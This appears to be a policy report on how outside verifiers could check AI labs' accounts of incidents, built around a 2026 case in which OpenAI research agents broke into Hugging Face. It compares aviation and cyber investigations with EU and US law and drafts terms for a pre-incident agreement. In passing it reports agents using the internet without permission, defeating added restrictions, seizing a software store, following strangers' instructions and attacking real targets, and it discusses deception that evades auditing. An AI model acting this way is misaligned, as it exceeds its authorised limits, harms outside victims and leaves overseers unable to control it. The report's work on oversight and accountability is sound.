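Among these laws, only the EU's expressly lets a public authority examine the model. The European Commission can demand documents and information from the provider, and it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the provider's interface or by other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that refuse access or supply misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

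Outside experts can also push the Commission to act. Its scientific panel, which began work in June with 60 members, can issue a formal alert when a model presents a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) explains that an alert triggers the Commission's investigative powers, and that a third of the panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider. No more than three members may come from any one country, which makes it harder for one government to steer the panel.

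The Commission's powers are weakest over unreleased models, which were involved in the worst incidents of 2026. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A lab could argue that this exemption covers a prototype it never intended to release, even if agents running on it broke into another company. The Commission could respond that a released model had also taken part, or that the lab's general safety measures were at issue. Resolving this dispute could take longer than the technical inquiry. The Commission also doesn't have to publish what it learns, and it has said very little about the report it received on the German wiki.

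According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits will happen whether or not anything has gone wrong. An auditor who comes every year can notice that a lab has stopped recording some tests, or that staff never pass alerts to the people who write incident reports. But an annual audit could come up to a year after an incident, and an auditor who samples a lab's procedures may never read the relevant transcript.

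California's SB 813 would require the state's Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organisations, which can test frontier models before release, by 1 January 2028. The Assembly gave the bill its final approval on 30 August. The governor had until the end of September to sign or veto it, so The Next Web's article of 5 September does not show whether it became law. Almost anybody can call themselves an independent assessor, and certification could solve that problem, but it would not by itself oblige a lab to admit a certified organisation after a break-in.

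None of these measures settles who pays for an investigation. The Next Web discussed the California bill alongside the roughly $400,000 in free model use that OpenAI gave METR's team for a single incident. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI to read the evidence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge complained of flawed tools supplementing "completely inadequate human time". A regulator with a legal right to the transcripts but no budget for staff and computing would be less able to investigate than METR was.

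The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would cover a case like Hugging Face much more clearly than SB 53 does, because most of its triggers don't require harm. Until it becomes law, it gives no federal official the right to ask for anything.

### Subpoenas and official inquiries

Several US authorities have begun using their existing powers to investigate the Hugging Face incident. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices), a group of state attorneys general acting jointly, and four more acting separately, in Alabama, California, Florida and Montana. California's attorney general has served an investigative subpoena.

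A subpoena can obtain evidence that METR's agreement left out, namely emails, chat messages, minutes, and testimony from named managers, who can be penalized for lying. It does not require an invitation, and although OpenAI's lawyers can contest its scope, the company cannot itself limit it to seven questions and a few weeks in July. The FTC may be particularly well suited to checking public statements. If a company told customers that an incident was contained when its staff knew otherwise, the statement could count as deceptive whether or not any AI law applied.

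A letter from a single senator does not oblige anyone to answer, though a committee can follow it with a subpoena. In a letter his office released on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal accused OpenAI of dictating the terms of METR's audit and limiting its data to a single week. The substance of the accusation is largely right, since METR reported that nearly all its transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

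The attorneys general of California and Delaware have another source of leverage. Before they allowed OpenAI to become a public benefit corporation in October 2025, they secured 20 concessions. OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not its investors' returns, when they decide safety and security questions, and the company must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. Whether anyone applied that standard for safety decisions when OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July depends on what people knew and why they acted. Not For Private Gain wants the first annual report to explain how the Safety and Security Committee learned of the earlier incidents and what it did about them. It also doubts that a committee of part-time board members, with no known staff of its own, can supervise the company properly.

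Official inquiries have problems that technical investigators mostly avoid. Officials can take sides early. Alabama's attorney general announced an investigation into a "massive" data breach, although Hugging Face had described access to a limited set of internal datasets and credentials. Prosecutors may keep their evidence secret for years, or settle without publishing it. They also need someone who can interpret a transcript. A subpoena for "all logs" could produce hundreds of millions of files, and lawyers would have to choose which to read, as METR did, but without its experience.

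A British parliamentary committee has asked for the unredacted version of METR's report on AI research at Anthropic. The request tests whether a legislature can see evidence that an evaluator has seen but isn't allowed to publish. METR's redactions protect Anthropic's information, so METR probably can't hand over the full text unless Anthropic agrees. British committees can formally demand documents, but they have little practical power to enforce those demands against organisations in California. If Anthropic let members read the report in confidence, they could judge whether the redacted evidence supported METR's conclusions, but the public would have to rely on their judgement.

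### Does studying the model protect the managers?

Nguyen and colleagues think many investigators are asking the wrong question when they begin with why the model behaved as it did. They argue that describing agents as "rogue" or "misaligned" makes the incident sound like the act of an independent being, when people at OpenAI set the goals, loosened the rules and chose to continue. An inquiry that begins this way may end up helping the company defend itself.

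Their evidence is a 64-day timeline from the first warning signs on 26 May, through the decision to resume testing on 7 July, to the final shutdown. The last part is relevant to a claim companies make after almost every incident, that the incident is over. OpenAI confirmed its models' involvement on 20 July but did not shut down the research models until 23 July. It stopped training and running them on 25 July. On 29 July, eight days after first telling the public about its models' role, it found one last version still active.

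A strong objection to the scope of the METR investigation is that the team could report that 700 agents joined the attack, but not why managers had allowed another round of tests. Its report therefore contains very little about the people who could have stopped the agents.

Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI could have stopped the test, but the restrictions it added in early July failed within days, and only a study of the agents' behaviour can explain how. The article also goes too far in treating the dismissals as punishment for raising alarms about internal processes, which OpenAI denies and nobody has established.

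Evidence about models can also strengthen a case against managers. In Anthropic's reruns, Mythos 5 kept attacking despite clearer signs that its targets were real. A manager who had seen those results and still left a test connected to the internet would have a harder time calling the outcome unforeseeable. The inquiries into models and managers therefore depend on each other, but they require different investigators. METR's staff can interpret a chain of thought, while a lawyer with a subpoena can ask who read the alert. Most of the 64-day timeline comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, so until an outsider sees the emails, even the case against OpenAI's managers rests largely on the company's account.

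### How fast each route works

New York's 72-hour rule would have been the quickest of the state reporting duties if it had applied in July. If the 72 hours had started with OpenAI's confirmation on 20 July, a report would have been due on 23 July, ten days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. California's deadline would have come 22 days after the attack ended, if the incident qualified. METR published after 44 days, Blumenthal's letter came after 58, and The New York Times reported the FTC's inquiry after 79. When Nguyen and colleagues wrote in November, 113 days after the attack, nearly everything the public knew still came from OpenAI, METR, Redwood Research and Hugging Face, and none of the paper's main sources came from a subpoena.

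A 72-hour report would have given OpenAI's first account of events to an official, and a subpoena might eventually show whether that account was honest. The hosting firm in the Larkfield case can't wait for a court and gains little from a confidential report to another government office. The firm would be better off if the law also required the lab to tell the victim and to keep every relevant record from the first day, so that investigators could still examine the records later.

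An employee could have raised the alarm sooner than any of them. Someone at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face began. SB 53's whistleblower protections were already in force. To be sure of being covered, that person would have had to work on safety, recognise a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law in what still looked like a misbehaving test, and report it to a manager or the government rather than to METR.

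## How aviation and cybersecurity check a company's account

When an airliner crashes, engineers from the company that built it usually help to investigate. They know the aircraft best, but their employer may be at fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, has handled this conflict of interest for decades by accepting the manufacturer's help but keeping control of the inquiry. OpenAI and METR had to invent their arrangement in a week, after the Hugging Face attack was over.

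### The party system

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has about 400 employees and each year investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents, plus about 500 on railways, roads, water and pipelines. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, it handles this workload partly by naming other organisations as "parties" that supply expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, is by law a party to every aviation case. The NTSB chooses the others, which usually include the operator and the makers of the aircraft and engines (NTSB, 2024).

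After a major accident, the NTSB sends a team of investigators to the site, led by an investigator-in-charge. At the first meeting, the leader names the parties to the investigation and assigns their staff to groups. Each group documents one aspect of the accident under an NTSB employee. Every party appoints a coordinator with enough authority to answer requests quickly. The parties may send only people with useful technical knowledge, which rules out lawyers, insurers and most executives.

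Company staff who take part in an NTSB investigation must sign the *Certification of Party Representative*. They accept that no party may withhold anything relevant, and that the NTSB can remove a party for harming the investigation. They must take new information to their group's leader first, and need permission to share it with colleagues outside the investigation. A manufacturer can warn airlines about a dangerous part once the investigator-in-charge has approved the text of the warning.

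Before leaving the site, each group writes down the facts it has established. Every member signs these notes, and anyone who still disagrees adds a written objection. The group's leader later drafts a factual report and invites comments, but doesn't need the members' agreement. The factual reports go into a public file.

NTSB staff then do the analysis without the companies. The companies can still submit their own theory of the cause, which also goes into the public file. The Board finalizes the report at a public meeting where the parties may not speak.

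METR's team worked under very different terms at OpenAI.

| | A manufacturer in an NTSB investigation | OpenAI in METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The NTSB decides | Seven agreed questions; OpenAI chose the dates |
| Evidence | The company may withhold nothing relevant | The team asked for data and OpenAI selected it |
| Drafts | The company comments on the facts only | OpenAI commented on the whole report, including emphasis and tone |
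| Trade secrets | The company marks them, and federal rules govern their treatment | OpenAI could remove nearly any non-public information |
| Company statements during the inquiry | No opinions or analysis | OpenAI gave its own account on its blog and at a conference |

Aircraft makers share their trade secrets with investigators. Similarly, an AI lab can justify limits on publishing its proprietary evidence, but not withholding it from investigators.

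The NTSB punishes parties that break the agreement. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 in Oregon. That June a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished details of the investigation and suggested possible causes. The NTSB announced in *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) that Boeing would stay a party but lose access to the information the inquiry produced. It also said it would subpoena Boeing to a hearing, where the company, unlike the other parties, would not be allowed to question anyone.

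These penalties were modest. ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation* explains that the NTSB cannot issue fines and may have kept Boeing as a party to the investigation because it needed the company's experts. A verifier would depend at least as heavily on a lab's engineers, and METR, unlike the NTSB, has no subpoena power.

A narrower version of aviation's ban on public statements would suit AI better. The lab would announce the basic facts at once, but wouldn't announce a cause while investigators were still looking for it. Under that rule, Anthropic would not have had to withdraw its July explanation. The full ban would hide more in AI than in aviation, because the public can learn of a crash from the wreckage even if the manufacturer is silent, while a lab's statement may be the only sign that an internal-only model has misbehaved. The full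 ban would also bind a victim that joined the inquiry. As a party, Hugging Face would have needed permission to publish its timeline of the attack, which gave outsiders something to compare with OpenAI's account.

Wreckage also stays largely unchanged, whereas a lab can retrain, patch or delete a model for good safety reasons before an investigator arrives. Signing a party agreement afterwards would not restore the original model.

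### Deadlines, and leaving out blame

International rules require a preliminary report within 30 days of an aircraft accident, though the country leading the investigation may keep it confidential. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), says a public final report should follow within 12 months if possible. If it doesn't, the country must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

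Under aviation's 30-day deadline, counted from the last attack on Hugging Face, a preliminary report would have been due on 12 August. METR's team had submitted a draft on 7 August, so it could have met that deadline. The draft had large gaps, but gaps are acceptable in a preliminary report if it sticks to facts and readers know that a fuller one is coming.

The aviation deadline runs from the date of the event, which doesn't suit AI. Airlines know at once when they have lost a plane, but OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare breach. A report due 30 days after the breach could have been overdue before anyone knew it had happened.

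Aviation investigators also aim only to prevent further accidents and do not apportion fault or liability, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. Prosecutors and regulators can still run their own inquiries. The NTSB passed details of Boeing's briefing to the Justice Department, and facts from its investigations can eventually reach the courts.

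This separation could help establish what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack, a question that METR's agreement left out. The on-call employees who advised that the test could continue would probably speak more freely to someone who was not deciding whether to punish them. However, an NTSB-style inquiry cannot stop an employer from dismissing a witness. It also wouldn't satisfy critics who want managers held responsible, but the state attorneys general can pursue that separately.

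Government investigators can have conflicts of interest too. ICAO reported in March 2026 that some countries had ended accident investigations or transferred them entirely to other organisations, so the safety report came late or never. New guidance suggests that a country with a conflict could delegate the inquiry to another country or invite observers. ICAO also clarified that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. The changes apply to ICAO's 193 member countries only from November 2028. A government whose own agencies use a lab's models could delegate an inquiry into that lab much sooner.

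### How Microsoft came to correct its statement

In 2022 the Biden administration created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major computer intrusions. Barnabi notes in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* that the board's founders modelled it on the NTSB. The board's third review is the closest precedent for checking a lab's claim about the cause of an incident.

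In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China got into the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The State Department noticed first and alerted Microsoft on 16 June.

On 6 September Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had got the key. It said that a system had crashed in 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, known as a crash dump, with the key inside. It thought the hackers had probably found the dump through an engineer's account. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that Microsoft realised soon after publishing that it had found no crash dump containing the key. Microsoft admitted this to the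 Board in November but left the public statement as it was.

The Board repeatedly asked Microsoft whether it would correct its original statement. The company once replied that explaining how it was considering an update would reveal privileged legal advice. It published a correction on 12 March 2024, 188 days after the original statement and eight days before the date on the Board's report. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who thought the company knew how the attackers got the key could not judge whether attackers could still use the same route.

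The Board never found out how the hackers got the key, but it exposed the false claim by asking what evidence supported it. Asking for evidence takes far less time and access than a new investigation. A verifier could likewise ask OpenAI what evidence supports its statement that the Hugging Face incident had no impact on customers' data.

The question revealed the error only because Microsoft answered it honestly. Even then, the Board knew for four months that the public explanation was wrong, while Microsoft's customers did not. A verifier with the right to correct a false statement before finishing its report could have told customers sooner.

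Other parts of Microsoft's account were harder to check because the victims lacked records. British victims had not bought the company's premium logging, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre struggled to verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity. Microsoft first told the US Commerce Department that hackers had accessed its data on 21 June, but logs later showed access from 6 June. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reproduced much of the attack but could not forge the token without the stolen key. METR's team similarly could not run OpenAI's internal-only model. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide basic security logs by default and at no extra charge.

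### What the Board lacked, and how it ended

The Board could not compel anyone to cooperate. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) explains that the Board had no subpoena, regulatory or enforcement powers. It also couldn't choose its own cases, since only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could assign one. Microsoft cooperated fully, but a company with more to hide could have refused.

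The Biden administration supported giving the Board a limited subpoena power, which only its government members could vote to use. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told lawmakers that subpoenas would help where companies had profits to protect, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The newspaper also predicted that conflicts of interest would be hard to eliminate, because security experts move between government and the private sector. The Department of Homeland Security's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have required private members to stay out of any matter in which their employer had a financial interest. A similar rule for AI might exclude much of the available expertise.

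On 20 January 2025 the department's acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including the Board. TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board axed in DHS cost-cutting move* quotes his stated aim of "eliminating the misuse of resources". Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Board had recently begun investigating a China-backed group's hacking of nine American telecommunications companies. A verifier that a minister can dismiss by memo still depends on the government, even though it is independent of the company it checks.

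Congress is considering replacements. A bill from Senator Ed Markey would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would choose its five members, subject to the Senate's approval, and each would serve for five years. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that the board could subpoena witnesses, study near misses and employ its own forensic experts, but would not assign legal fault. These powers would give it most of what its predecessor lacked. But its reviews would cover attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face may not count as either. To investigate the attack on Hugging Face, the board might have to treat it as evidence of weaknesses in the AI supply chain, which it could also investigate. In November DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber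 and AI review board*, reported a separate bipartisan proposal.

### Investigators on retainer

Many companies keep a security firm on an incident-response retainer, under which the firm agrees in advance to help investigate if the client suffers a breach. The contract usually sets the price, the people to call and a maximum response time, often measured in hours. The firm may also learn the client's network and rehearse an attack with its staff. After a real attack, it can start copying logs sooner than a firm the client still had to find and hire.

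Labs could easily prepare in the same way. But the usual retainer covers networks and servers, so a lab would need a second one with people who understand how models behave.

Having a security firm on retainer doesn't make it independent, because the firm works for the company that was breached, and that company normally decides who sees the report. Lawyers often commission the work so that the company can keep it out of court. This doesn't always succeed. In 2020 a US federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a report by the security firm Mandiant to customers who were suing the bank, partly because the bank had Mandiant on retainer before its breach and would have wanted such a report anyway. Rulings like that give companies a reason to put less in writing. An AI lab that wanted the public to believe its investigators would have to give up control of the report when it signed the contract.

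### The 90-day limit

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a security researcher who finds a flaw in a product reports it privately to the maker and allows time for a fix before publishing. The customary limit is 90 days, which Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to establish. After that, the researcher can publish without the maker's consent, even if the flaw has not been fixed. Project Zero allows only seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

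Under this custom, software researchers publish their findings even if the company stalls, whereas most of the access agreements that labs signed in 2026 let a company delay publication by stalling. Verifiers would benefit greatly from being able to publish despite a company's delays, but software researchers can insist on this because they already hold the evidence. The volunteers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki also had their own evidence, while METR's team could see transcripts only on OpenAI's terms.

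Ninety days is far too long for an incident claim, since a lab can correct a false statement without writing and distributing a software fix. A 90-day period starting at the end of the Hugging Face attack would have run until 11 October, more than six weeks after METR published.

Sometimes the lab itself has to report an incident. OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare breach to an address for security tips from the public. Such addresses are a normal way to report a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, but after a break-in the lab needs to reach a named person who will answer the phone. Microsoft also had trouble getting warnings through in 2023, when some victims took them for spam and the FBI ended up arranging to notify every account owner it had identified.

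AI researchers have also lacked agreed rules for reporting flaws in models. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop at which Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that he knew whom to tell about a flaw, and when, when he tested ordinary software, but not when he tested AI. A flaw in one model can affect every company that builds on it, so telling only the developer may not be enough. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a version of coordinated disclosure for AI with its own adjudication process. Such a process would also be useful after an incident, since a lab and an outsider may disagree about whether a model did anything wrong.

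### What makes people report

All these methods depend on someone learning that an incident has happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews how nine American industries collect incident reports: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

Wei and Heim found that a single system rarely serves both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer their mistakes. Industries that want both may need separate systems. Companies generally make compulsory reports to a regulator, while people who report voluntarily are often more willing to trust a body that can't punish them. Wei and Heim's best example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA does not regulate airlines and can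 promise anonymity and some protection from liability.

California's reporting law for frontier labs is closer to the compulsory kind, since the state can seek penalties. A body that cannot fine anyone could run a confidential channel alongside it. With such a channel, an OpenAI employee who saw agents using the internet without permission in May could have reported a near miss without deciding whether it was a catastrophic risk. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, where many pilots could have filed a given report, because perhaps a dozen people at a lab know about a particular test.

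Reports also need to come from many kinds of sources. For pesticides, these include farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories, because no one group sees all the harm. Evidence about AI agents is similarly scattered among labs, cloud companies, website owners and victims. But the moderator of the German wiki thought the agents' posts were spam, so that case might have gone unreported even if there had been a well-known reporting line.

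Wei and Heim chose industries with well-developed reporting systems and looked for common practices. Because they didn't compare these with failed systems, they can't show which practices made the successful ones work. Their point about punishment is still persuasive, because it follows from what a person risks by reporting.

More reports would soon leave verifiers with more incidents than they could investigate. The Cyber Safety Review Board finished three reviews in its first three years. OpenAI alone published 19 cases of misbehaving agents within a month, and labs can now search hundreds of millions of transcripts for more. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident but only significant accidents in other kinds of transport. AI verifiers will need a similar threshold, and the lab involved should not decide which incidents meet it.

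## What an agreement made before an incident should contain

When Larkfield publishes its six sentences on Thursday, it holds the transcripts, the traffic records and the only copy of the model. Anyone who wants to check the statement has to bargain with Larkfield for access. A pre-incident agreement is a contract or rule, settled before anything goes wrong, that fixes who may check the lab's account, with what access, by when, and what they may publish. The case for having one rests on three premises:

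1. After an incident, the lab controls most of the evidence.
2. Delay costs the lab less than it costs everyone else.
3. A verifier who wants another invitation has a reason to give way.

A verifier who starts negotiating after a break-in would probably accept worse terms than one who negotiated earlier. A lab that signs early also doesn't know which terms will hurt it. If it turns out to be blameless, it will want a verifier whom people believe.

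### Testing the argument

One could argue that a verifier bargains best in the week after a break-in, when the lab is under the most public pressure. OpenAI agreed terms with METR eight days after admitting its models' role in the Hugging Face breach, although nothing obliged it to. Labs also don't control all the evidence. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* notes that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from its own side.

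But although the pressure got METR an invitation, the terms weren't good. OpenAI offered two days on site, on dates it had chosen. The pressure also faded, and the pilots that OpenAI signed in November gave assessors much less than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised in September. The best time to negotiate is probably soon after an incident, while people still remember it, and before the next one gives the lab particular records to protect.

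Delay is most likely to help the lab in the first few weeks, when the lab's account is the only one. But a lab with a good defence would want a credible finding before lawsuits arrive. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that an advocacy group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September, and that Altman declined an invitation to testify to a Senate subcommittee the next day. Delay also improved METR's report, because OpenAI used the time to find more data. An agreement therefore needs a firm deadline for a first finding and a more flexible one for the final report.

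METR has admitted that its hopes for future access affected some of its judgement calls. Signing an agreement before an incident would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the lab could still decline to renew. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. To meet that objection, an agreement should run for several years, and no cancellation should take effect while an incident is open.

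The most practical objection to strict terms is that labs may refuse to sign any agreement that contains them. METR's visit to OpenAI, though imperfect, was more useful than a contract no lab would accept. An agreement should therefore require only three things: the lab preserves the evidence, a named verifier publishes a first finding by a fixed date, and the verifier may say what the lab refused to show. These terms don't require the lab to publish trade secrets, and the lab and the verifier can negotiate any others.

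Outsiders can also put pressure on labs to sign. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, Kahn (2026) reported in January Miles Brundage's prediction that large customers, insurers and investors would demand independent audits. The companies that signed the White House Accord have already accepted the principle, pledging, in Anthropic's words, to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Legislation could add to the pressure. Reuters (2026) reported in July that six House members from both parties had proposed requiring security audits by government-accredited auditors. A lab that expects such a law has some reason to sign voluntary terms it can help write.

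### AEF-1 and the assurance levels

Two existing documents cover some of what an agreement should contain. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI systems, sets baseline terms for independent evaluations. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the lab, and their pay must not depend on their results. They choose their own methods. Readers should learn who did the evaluation, what it covered, and what limits the lab placed on access and publication.

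These terms on conflicts, payment, methods and disclosure are good for a planned evaluation, but that account of AEF-1 mentions no trigger, duty to preserve evidence or emergency deadline.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much readers can rely on an audit. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Estimated cost | What the audit could still miss |
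|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its chain of thought and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal calculations, samples of logs, decision records and staff | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, all relevant staff, and internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
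| 4, very high | Continuous | As level 3, with several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and says the most advanced labs should reach level 2 soon. It estimated in January that level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. At level 2, auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they could confirm Larkfield's denial only by assuming that Larkfield was honest. A verifier working today should state that assumption in the finding.

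The paper covers more of what an incident requires than AEF-1 does, including access, interviews, disputes, redactions and refusals. It recommends a review after any serious incident and prompt answers for auditors. But it sets no deadline in hours or days, and the shortest audit it describes typically takes a few weeks. Some of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could win much of the work it recommends, so its estimates of what is feasible may be optimistic.

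### What should start the clock

A trigger clause could read:

> This agreement takes effect when the lab learns that one of its models may have entered an outside system, affected people outside its task or defeated a control. It also takes effect when the verifier receives a credible outside report of such an event, even if the lab denies it.

The second sentence matters most, because labs already accept something like the first. Curi (2026) notes in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that OpenAI's voluntary reporting framework brings in outside auditors for more complex incidents. But a lab that denies an incident will not classify it as complex. The labs' own Frontier Model Forum recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which does not commit any lab to having one.

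The verifier should decide whether an outside report is credible, using the conditions that the volunteers' report on the German wiki met.

Labs will object to the burden, since incidents are frequent and a rival could submit dozens of weak reports. The agreement should therefore keep the first step small. Every trigger would oblige the lab to preserve records and answer a few specific questions, and the verifier would then choose which cases deserve a full inquiry.

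### Choosing and paying the verifier

An agreement should name at least two organisations, one that understands how models behave and one that investigates computer intrusions, with a substitute for each. Security retainers already work this way for networks. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes making one lead auditor responsible for the whole team, which would prevent a gap between the two kinds of work. The lab shouldn't make the final choice, but it could agree to a list of qualified organisations for an outside body to choose from when an incident occurs.

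Substitutes are necessary because the best-qualified candidate may have a conflict of interest. Anthropic says it is in early discussions to make Hugging Face one of its evaluators. Hugging Face staff know better than most what an attack by AI agents looks like, but the company could not impartially verify an incident in which it was the victim.

Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold its equity or depend on it financially. Financial auditors often worry when one client supplies more than 10 or 15% of their revenue. AI verifiers would find it hard to stay below that share because there are so few frontier labs. METR avoids the problem by taking no fee, but few organisations could afford to do this. According to Tech Policy Press, the funding of independent assessors is "brittle and unsustainable", and many are small enough to become dependent on the companies they assess.

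A pooled fund would be better. Each lab would pay a fixed annual sum, whether or not it had an incident, and somebody other than the labs would distribute the money. The fund should also insure verifiers against lawsuits over findings made in good faith. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors may otherwise refuse the riskiest cases, because the damages could far exceed their fees.

Every finding should include a standard disclosure about the auditor. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template that covers how the auditor was selected, its conflicts of interest and pay, and the access, time, computing power and budget it had. Such a form would add little work and would let readers compare inquiries.

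### Preserving the evidence

Within a day of the trigger, the lab should stop deleting relevant records, copy them, and give an outsider a hash that would reveal later changes. It should also keep a working copy of the model with its instructions and tools.

The Hugging Face case shows why the agreement can't wait until an incident. OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken control of its software store, and it switched to a fresh installation the next day. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI attested that the switch erased every message on the board the agents had been using. The switch was a sensible repair, but OpenAI could have copied the board first.

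Companies already know how to preserve evidence. When a company expects a lawsuit, its lawyers tell staff to keep relevant documents, and American courts can penalise a company that destroys them. AI raises a particular security objection, since a lab may not want to keep a dangerous model in working order. The lab could encrypt the model so that unlocking it requires two keys, and give one to the verifier, so that neither could run it alone.

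### Access and computing power

Verifiers should be able to search the relevant records themselves and run the models involved. The closest existing arrangement is the employee-like access that Anthropic announced in October it had started giving a METR team. Labs will object that a search could expose trade secrets, and this objection has some merit when the verifier also works with their competitors.

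Companies negotiating a merger often use a "clean team", whose members can read the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. A verifier could similarly let only a few staff see a lab's secrets and bar them from working with rival labs for a fixed period, while the rest of its staff continue to work with those labs.

The verifier also has confidential information to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that a lab shouldn't see an evaluator's tests, and explores using cryptography and special hardware to keep both sides' information private. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models outside normal use. For now, a verifier will probably have to read the records on the lab's premises, under a contract that forbids the lab from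 watching the verifier's searches.

The agreement should include a clause on computing power. METR's team used about $400,000 of OpenAI credits in six days, as much as a level 1 audit might cost. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the paradox that investigators may need AI to investigate AI. The agreement could at least give them a different model from the one under investigation. If the lab ran a downloadable model on an isolated machine in its own building, the verifier would not have to send transcripts to a rival lab or use a model to judge its own conduct. In July, Hugging Face used a downloadable model to analyse the attack on its systems.

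### Interviews, lawsuits and the police

The verifier should be able to privately interview anyone involved, and the lab should promise in writing not to punish staff for what they tell the verifier. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes interviews from level 1, but the auditor can speak to all relevant staff only at level 3.

A lab's lawyers will resist this term more than almost any other. The group suing OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack broke California's computer-access law, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". In a case like that, a court might order a verifier to hand over interview notes. But companies sometimes overstate legal privilege, which protects what an employee told the company's lawyer, not the underlying facts. The Larkfield engineer could tell a verifier that the alert came on Friday without repeating any legal advice. The lab should list the documents it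 withholds as privileged, and employees should be free to bring their own lawyers. No contract can prevent some employees from saying nothing.

Police inquiries can also justify delaying a report. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Had there been a human attacker, an early report might have warned them. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rule on cyber incidents, a listed company can delay disclosing a serious incident if the attorney general states in writing that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety, at first for up to 30 days. A lab should not be able to delay a finding merely by saying that the police are involved, so an agreement could similarly require a written request from the authorities with an end date.

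### Control of scope and publication

An incident inquiry should begin with the lab's claims, but the verifier must be free to follow the evidence to other dates, models and decisions. One OpenAI researcher told METR's team that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. This training might explain why so many agents obeyed instructions from strangers on a message board, but the team could not investigate because the question was outside the agreed scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let auditors adjust their scope as they learn more. To ease fears of an endless search, the verifier should give a written reason for each extension. The lab could appeal, but the work would continue during the appeal.

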